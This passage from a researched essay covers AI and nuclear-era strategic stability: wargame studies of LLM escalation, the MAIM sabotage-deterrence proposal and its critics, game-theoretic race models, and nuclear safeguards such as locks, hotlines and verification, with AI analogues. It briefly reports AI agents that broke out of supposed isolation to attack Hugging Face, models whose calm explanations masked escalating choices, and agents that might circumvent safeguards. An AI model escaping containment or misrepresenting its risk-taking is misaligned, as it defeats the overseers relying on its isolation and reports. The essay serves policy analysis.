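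It is also hard to call a model reckless without knowing what people would do in the same game. With nothing real at stake, they might gamble on the last turn too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison between six models and groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and by the second round the models hardly did better than that. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the exercises went on, while the models' explanations emphasised cooperation and reducing risk, so a calm explanation is weak evidence that a model's advice is cautious.

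A stronger version of Payne's experiment would run each story both with and without a deadline, and repeat every game dozens of times. It would also compare his scoring with one that makes nuclear war far worse than defeat for both sides. If GPT-5.2 stopped using nuclear weapons at the deadline under the new scoring, it was probably just playing well under the original rules. If it still used them, there would be much more reason to worry about its advice. The experiment would also have experienced officials play the same games, with the same information and options.

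Governments also need to know whether AI advice changes what people decide. Researchers could randomly assign some teams of officials an AI adviser and others only human staff, then compare how often each group escalated. The earlier wargame about secret access to nuclear command had 115 teams, so an experiment of this size is feasible. Some of the AI advisers should give deliberately wrong advice, to test whether officials notice. The test should also use the exact system a government plans to adopt. Jensen and colleagues point out that a system's instructions, documents and tools could make it behave differently from the basic model.

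## Could threats of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

Threats of sabotage might slow a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks), but they probably wouldn't stop a state that thought it was about to win. They could also lead to a new kind of brinkmanship, because each government would have to guess how close its rival was to winning and how much sabotage that rival would tolerate.

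*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

### What the plan would threaten

Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the claim that no major power could tolerate a rival on the verge of superintelligence. The rival might use its AI to invent weapons that let it dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI, which might then kill everyone. Either possibility would give other states a reason to stop the project.

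The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their own successors. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take one year, and a small lead could become a decisive one.

A rival could respond in steps, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

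1. Spies read the developers' messages and study their facilities.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres, although the proposal treats this as probably unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

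Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and saboteurs could interfere during construction.

They also suggest ways to keep sabotage from escalating into war. Governments would explain in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They would develop better cyber weapons so that they wouldn't need missiles. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

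### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is close to AI dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or disables a project, at least at first |
| How visible the trigger is | Missiles in flight are usually easy to detect | Progress in AI research can be hard to see or judge |
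| Whether the response would work | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| How long the arrangement must last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify each other's projects |

Much of the table follows Wildeford and Delaney's comparison in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They also point out that the victim of a nuclear attack usually knows whom to punish, while a victim of sabotage may not.

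Hendrycks and Khoja answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They say critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, because a state that expects saboteurs to ruin its project has less reason to start, even if it will never learn who they were. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

The argument about attribution is right, but the comparison with Iran also exposes a weakness in the plan, because China and the United States could answer an attack with nuclear weapons and Iran could not. A threat meant to end a project already under way is also compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence.

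### Could a rival recognise a dangerous project?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a government could make. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and set off an unnecessary conflict. Or they might not notice a new kind of model that needed few chips until it was too late to act.

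Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior American officials said R1 surprised them. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and the same spying could help a government steal the secrets it needed to win the race.

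Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think states would spy on and sabotage each other anyway, so it is better to give them agreed steps and inspections. This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for sabotage, since a policy of acting on poor information could lead a government to do more harm.

Even with good information, governments would need to know which activity should prompt an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues single out fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this threshold comes too late. If automated research led to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would have almost no time to react. An earlier threshold would be hard to define, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming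 usually gets better at AI research too.

Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. States are supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but they can't make a precise threat until they learn from inspections what the other side is doing. They could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but he thinks the other side would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

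Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how much damage would provoke them.

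We can still only forecast when research will be automated. The comparison with infrastructure is weaker, because everyone notices when a country's electricity goes off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that we may already be seeing the early stages of AI improving itself, since AI agents now do so much of the programming. If so, the change to full automation could be gradual, with no single event that an inspector or spy could point to.

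### Would sabotage stop the project?

Abecassis doubts that threats of sabotage would stop a race to superintelligence. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they can often notice interference and restart from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never halted it, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

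Bombing has similar limits. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. Leading AI projects need enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. These are good reasons to expect sabotage to cause serious delays. A delay would matter greatly if the attacker used it to catch up or negotiate, but the threat of one might not deter the other side from trying to build superintelligence.

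Rehman et al. explain why threats of sabotage would not stop a race. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so the threat can be weak. Suppose AI dominance would bring a state a net gain (v) of 990, and a failed project would bring a loss (D) of 10. By the earlier formula for acceptable risk, v/(v + D), the state should go ahead unless the chance of failure is above 99 per cent. Under MAD the threat is much stronger, because D includes the loss of the state's own cities.

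An attacker could strengthen the threat by adding punishment, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI. But Abecassis notes in the MIRI essay that this would make escalation much more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The threat might push a rival towards less risky methods, and protecting a project against sabotage would take money away from research. A rival that refused all negotiation would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for slowing a race, but it is more modest than the original claim that any state seeking an AI monopoly "must assume" that competitors will disable its project.

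### Would the victim accept it?

A government might hesitate to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Firing missiles at a data centre would be an act of war in response to training an AI model, which today is normal business.

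Hendrycks and Khoja think these attitudes will change as governments realise what superintelligence could do. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. But both sides can believe they are defending themselves. If American leaders thought they needed superintelligence to protect their country from China, they would hardly see Chinese sabotage as a proportionate response.

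The case for sabotage also depends on how much the winner would gain. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get far enough ahead to dominate, since China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Even then, nuclear weapons might protect the loser. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every weapon would probably miss dozens of warheads.

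If those critics are right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and a war to prevent that loss would make little sense. Mueller has since helped develop an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes that the United States make itself more resilient to whatever AI its adversaries build, without trying to win the race or hold it back.

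### Where brinkmanship could enter

A developer could approach an unclear line gradually, the way Schelling's child waded into the water. It might let AI do half of its research, then three-quarters, then nearly all of it, and no single step would seem worth a war. Its rival could respond by ruining a training run, then shutting down a power station. Each side would be raising the risk of war in the hope that the other would stop first.

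Hendrycks and Khoja accept something close to this as a last resort. They say that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But secret sabotage is a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide an attack. A developer who blames bad luck won't learn that anyone objected. A developer might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

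Under MAIM, a government that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its progress, spread its work over many sites and publish false information. Its rival knows this, so finding no evidence of progress offers little reassurance. In the AI Frontiers article, Arnold describes how this could lead to a spiral in which each side considers attacking first because it thinks the other is about to.

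The danger is greatest when a government thinks it will soon lose the ability to attack. Suppose it suspects that a rival's project would lead to a defeat, which it values at −100. An attack now would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, but would bring expected retaliation valued at −20, whether or not the project was harmless. By next year the government will know the truth, and the project won't have finished. If it could attack just as effectively then, it should wait for the evidence. But if the rival will have moved the project safely underground by then, the government does better to attack now if it thinks the chance that its suspicion is true is above 25 per cent. At that threshold, three out of four attacks would hit a harmless project.

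A second-strike capability reduces the pressure to act early in a nuclear crisis, but under MAIM a state that waits too long may no longer be able to do anything useful. This risk supports the proposal to leave data centres unfortified, which would keep the option of attacking later. It also explains why even a rumour of an underground data centre could cause a crisis.

### When do states attack to prevent a shift in power?

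Preventive attacks forestall a future shift in power and result from the commitment problem that such a shift creates. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but did not attack.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches human abilities, by examining the factors that make states more or less likely to attack. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because officials who take AGI seriously may prepare for it better but may also see more reason to attack a rival that is close to building it.

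Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacks on the rival's AI programme might fail. Citing Burdette and Demelash among others, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

But they also note that Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Another leader might take a similar risk if it became obvious that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also become more dangerous if each side thought the outcome would decide the race.

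In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. So a state already at war will attack data centres, at least in countries without nuclear weapons. The bombing is much weaker evidence that one nuclear power would start a war with another to destroy its data centres.

### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a model in which even the fear of a global catastrophe does not restrain two states racing to deploy AGI. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, hope that fear will restrain a race. In the model, V is the value of winning, I the cost of deployment, π the probability that the AI is safe, and D the loss each state suffers if it isn't. In the simplest case, the winner takes the whole prize, but both states suffer equally from a disaster.

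The state that deploys first can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I

If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect

−(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. The state should deploy if V is above I/π, however bad the disaster would be. If π = 0.8 and I = 10, that threshold is 12.5.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the first expression is above zero, which requires V to be above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D = 100, this second threshold is 37.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If V is 20, for example, the state expects −14 if it deploys and −20 if its rival does. It therefore deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did.

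If D rises to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 12.5 but the second rises to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which states race against their own interests.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of destroying all the rival's weapons and D is the loss from retaliation. A state that doesn't strike remains at peace, so waiting is worth 0 and D does not cancel out. The threshold for striking is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D, from 37.5 to 262.5 with the same numbers.

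The race gets worse if each state trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If the loss from a disaster is D = 1,000, deploying first seems to reduce the state's expected loss by 100, so it should deploy even if the AI is worth nothing to it. Tan therefore thinks that a smaller AI disaster might speed up the race instead of serving as a warning.

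One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With D = 100, promising the loser 40 per cent would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which the two states together would gain from deployment. But the winner might not keep that promise, which is another commitment problem.

### What if waiting makes disaster less likely?

Tan's result depends above all on the assumption that waiting does not lower the risk, because if one state holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous AI at the same moment. Suppose instead that the rival does this with probability q, and that otherwise nobody deploys. The threshold then becomes (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

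| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits | Threshold when D = 100 | Threshold when D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Tan's race) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% (as in Tan's nuclear case) | 37.5 | 262.5 |

So the size of the disaster matters if there is any chance that the rival will hold back, or if the rival would deploy later, after more safety research. Tan assumes that such research makes AI safer over time, but compares the two states at a single moment and so leaves out the benefit of delay.

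Tan defends the model as a description of a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The result does follow if leaders are that certain. But they seldom are, and their own decisions can affect what a rival does, which makes the model less convincing as a forecast.

According to Tan, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025 by studying the choice of whether to start a race. Their model begins as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Mutual restraint becomes stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, because neither side would then gain by racing alone.

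Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a table in *Against racing to AGI* to lay out the case for racing, which they reject. The table helps show how both results can be true. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The version below subtracts c, each state's expected loss from unsafe AI, from both payoffs if either state races.

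| This state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 − c |
| **Race** | 4 − c | 2 − c |

If the rival races, this state does better by 2 if it races too than if it holds back, whatever the value of c. This is Tan's cancellation. If the rival holds back, racing is worthwhile only if c is below 1. So when c is above 1, the state does best by matching whatever its rival does.

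The outcome then depends on what each side expects of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Threats of sabotage could help because only a state that races would be sabotaged, which gives it a reason not to race. But a government that finds saboteurs in its laboratories may conclude that its rival is racing and only wants to slow down a competitor.

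## Which safeguards reduced nuclear danger, and would they work for AI?

Missile submarines, weapon locks and hotlines probably made nuclear accidents and panics less dangerous, and governments could adopt them without trusting each other much. Verified arms limits took more cooperation, and most of them have lapsed. AI versions of the first three safeguards look feasible. Limits on AI would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure what software can do.

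### Forces that survive an attack

Leaders who expect to lose their weapons in a first strike have a reason to fire early. Forces that can survive the strike remove that reason. In the 1960s the United States protected part of its bomber fleet by keeping armed B-52s in the air around the clock, but these flights caused accidents. In January 1966 one B-52 broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares, and its four hydrogen bombs fell on and near the village. Two years later another crashed near Thule in Greenland with four aboard. The Air Force then ended the armed patrols. It could do so because missile submarines and buried missiles would by then have survived a Soviet attack.

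Submarines did not solve everything. Washington and Moscow both kept the option of launching their land-based missiles on warning.

The AI counterpart to hard-to-find submarines is a country's ability to keep working after an AI-enabled attack. A government that can restore its power grid and military networks has less reason to hit back before it knows who attacked. It can keep offline backups, separate its nuclear networks from other networks and practise working without computers. None of this needs a treaty or an inspector, so it is the easiest of the five safeguards to transfer to AI. But this resilience is harder to maintain than a submarine's concealment, which can last for decades, because programmers add new flaws to software every week.

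### Locks and two-person rules

Locks guard against theft, unauthorised use and some accidents. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found lone American sentries guarding nuclear weapons on allied aircraft. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the American weapons in Europe. These locks stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Two-person rules prevent anyone from handling or launching a weapon alone.

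Nobody is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without authority since the locks were introduced, but nobody had done so before then either, so the record is weak evidence that the locks work. A better argument is that they physically prevent a rogue officer without the codes from firing a weapon, which he could have done in 1960.

Militaries have resisted locks on nuclear weapons because they might delay a genuine order. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until the 1970s, which the Air Force denies. British missile submarines can still launch without a code from London. The American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, so the two-person rule applies only to people below the president.

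For AI, a military could require two people to approve any action that an agent takes outside its own network, and keep the means of shutting the agent down where the agent cannot reach it. But unlike a bomb, a capable agent might look for a way around its safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated. A thief who copies a model can also run it without the developer's controls, whereas a stolen bomb stays locked.

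Rivals can share ideas about coded locks for nuclear weapons more easily than the locks themselves. In December 1962 a Pentagon official described the American locks in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but did not give it the locks, and Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden off switch. China would have the same worry about American safety software.

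### Hotlines and incident agreements

A hotline reduces the danger that one side will misread the other's actions. In October 1962 Khrushchev's messages took many hours to reach Kennedy. The two governments opened a direct teletype link the following August. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. American aircraft took off towards a war zone where Soviet allies were fighting, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to help the ship.

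The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet captains had been playing chicken at sea, and the agreement banned mock attacks and set out signals for close encounters. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the agreement couldn't stop a deliberate collision, and in 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that Moscow claimed.

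Hotlines also fail when nobody answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to use silence to show displeasure, so an AI hotline could go unanswered in a crisis.

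### Verified limits

Arms limits can remove the weapons that make a crisis most dangerous. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the American Pershing II, which could hit the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which could look the same from outside, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts did this by measuring the neutrons that the missiles' warheads gave off.

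On-site inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, starting in 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. Without inspections, countries can cheat on a much larger scale. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then built an enormous secret programme to make such weapons.

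Limits can also fail by covering the wrong thing. A 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. A cap on computing power for AI would similarly encourage developers to get more out of the computing they were allowed. Suppose a treaty limits each project to 100 units of computing, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After three years, a project could stay within the treaty and still do what once took 800 units.

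Biological weapons are in some ways a closer parallel to AI than missiles are, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make pathogens, just as a data centre that runs a chatbot can also run a cyber operation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check, and that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will do harm. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, it adds that companies lead AI development, that AI is digital, and that it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

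Perry World House thinks people often overstate these obstacles. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement on military uses could outlast several generations of models. Because companies build the models, some testing methods are already public, which makes it easier to refer to them in an agreement. This argument is persuasive for rules on how armies use AI, but it helps less with a race between laboratories, where a few months could matter a great deal.

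Inspection can also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often reveals information a rival could use in a war. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence used the weapons inspections in Iraq to learn about Saddam Hussein's security forces. An inspector who examines an AI model closely enough to judge its abilities might also learn how to build it.

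### What an AI inspector could check

Satellites can see large data centres, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were working on. Inspectors could later read the fingerprints from some of the chips and compare them with the developer's records, without taking a copy of the model.

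Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a developer secretly used 1 per cent of its chips for a banned project and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of the chips used for that project. But random checks work only for chips that inspectors know about. They would also do little to stop a state from using a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

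AI could help with monitoring, for example by searching satellite images for construction. In 2021 American researchers found large new Chinese missile silo fields in commercial satellite images, and software could search far more ground than people can. But the same software could help track mobile missile launchers, so a tool used to verify a treaty might also make a rival's nuclear forces less secure.

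### More time to decide

Longer decision time reduces the danger from false alarms. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. Gorbachev responded within days by taking several hundred Soviet missiles off alert, and neither leader waited for a treaty. American pilots would no longer run to nuclear-armed planes after an alarm like the one in Wisconsin in 1962, because the planes aren't kept ready in peacetime.

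Later steps achieved less. In 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the targets within minutes and neither side could check whether the other had complied. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never opened. Such a centre might have helped with an alarm like the one the Norwegian rocket caused.

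A government could forbid its officers to launch nuclear weapons based only on an AI warning, or require a delay before any cyber operation that might affect a rival's nuclear systems. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. He also wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Delay is harder to accept in cyber defence, where an intruder may do damage within minutes. A sensible compromise would let software close its own side's connections at once but require human approval before it acted on anyone else's network.

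### Promises of human control

Governments have so far preferred promises to inspections. They differ in how much they cover.

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use |
| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States, jointly | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
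| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi, in Peru | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in a statement of policy within a defence law | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use |

The two statements from 2022 cover both a leader's decision and the information that reaches the leader, while the November 2024 statement covers only the decision. An AI system could therefore interpret the warning, choose the targets and draft the order without breaching the 2024 statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the two countries as agreeing to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is much broader than what they said.

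Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the 2024 statement an agreement, but he counted it as a win that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. Like the promise to stop aiming missiles, the statement can't be checked from outside. It could still matter, because an officer who wanted to automate a launch would have to argue against his president's public position.

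Few binding laws restrict military AI. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred spending on nuclear launches by autonomous AI, but it did not pass. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a nonbinding document that called for human control of nuclear use, but China did not.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The Trump administration showed little interest at first, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with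 alarming cyber abilities.

The two governments soon held a first dialogue on AI, during their regular trade talks in September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. On 25 September, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI incidents".

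Neither text defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The first step may be harder. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and the US government can't use a hotline to warn China about an incident it doesn't know about.

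It also matters who answers on the AI channel. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, leads the dialogue with a Chinese vice-premier through the trade talks, but the two countries' militaries and presidents would have to deal with an AI agent that broke into a nuclear command network. The militaries have their own contacts, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that their working group on crisis communication met on 2 and 3 November. Connecting those contacts to the AI channel would be an easy improvement.

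On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, Xi called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions.

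By Vaddi's test, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the 2024 statement, though it would cover far more if both sides meant what Bessent described. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

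Few experts expect much more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism among China, Russia and the United States, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

### Do safeguards make leaders bolder?

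The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. Leaders might similarly respond to nuclear safeguards by staying in crises longer. A leader willing to accept a 2 per cent total risk of nuclear war can stay in a crisis for about twenty days if the risk is 0.1 per cent a day. If weapon locks and hotlines halve the daily risk, he can stay for about forty days at the same total risk.

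He could even run more risk than he would with no safeguards, if their effect is oversold. If he believes that they have removed nine-tenths of the danger when they have removed only half, he will stay for 200 days and run a total risk of about 9.5 per cent.

But leaders don't choose all the risk. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, about half the danger from false alarms came from calm periods, when no leader was deliberately taking risks. If a safeguard halved the danger in both calm periods and crises, and leaders then took enough extra risk in crises to cancel the benefit there, the total danger would still fall by about a quarter.

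The history doesn't support a strong version of the objection. Kennedy and Khrushchev took enormous risks in 1962 with no hotline and few locks on their weapons, largely because they didn't know how dangerous the situation was, and danger restrains leaders only when they can see it. No later confrontation between the superpowers was as dangerous, although the fright of 1962 may explain that as well as the safeguards do. The safeguards didn't make leaders timid, either. Nixon sent nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace in 1969, and in October 1973 the United States put its forces on higher alert worldwide to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt.

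The wargame on secret access to nuclear command tests this more directly. Among teams without such access, those with a secure command system were no more likely to order nuclear alerts than those with a vulnerable one, so security alone didn't make them bolder. Among teams that could disable the enemy's weapons, those with a secure system used nuclear weapons more often, but there were so few teams that this could be chance.

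South Asia gives the objection more support. India and Pakistan have a military hotline and agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, yet India's strikes have gone deeper into Pakistan with each crisis. Moeed Yusuf, a Pakistani scholar who later became national security adviser, argued in 2018 that both countries manage their crises with Washington's reaction in mind. A government that expects the Americans to step in has less reason to hold back. Better missiles and angry voters also help explain the deeper strikes, so nobody can say how much this expectation contributed.

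The AI companies may have made a similar mistake in 2026. OpenAI let about 1,200 agents practise attacks at once, presumably believing they were isolated. A military that trusted its own barriers as much might give its agents more dangerous work.
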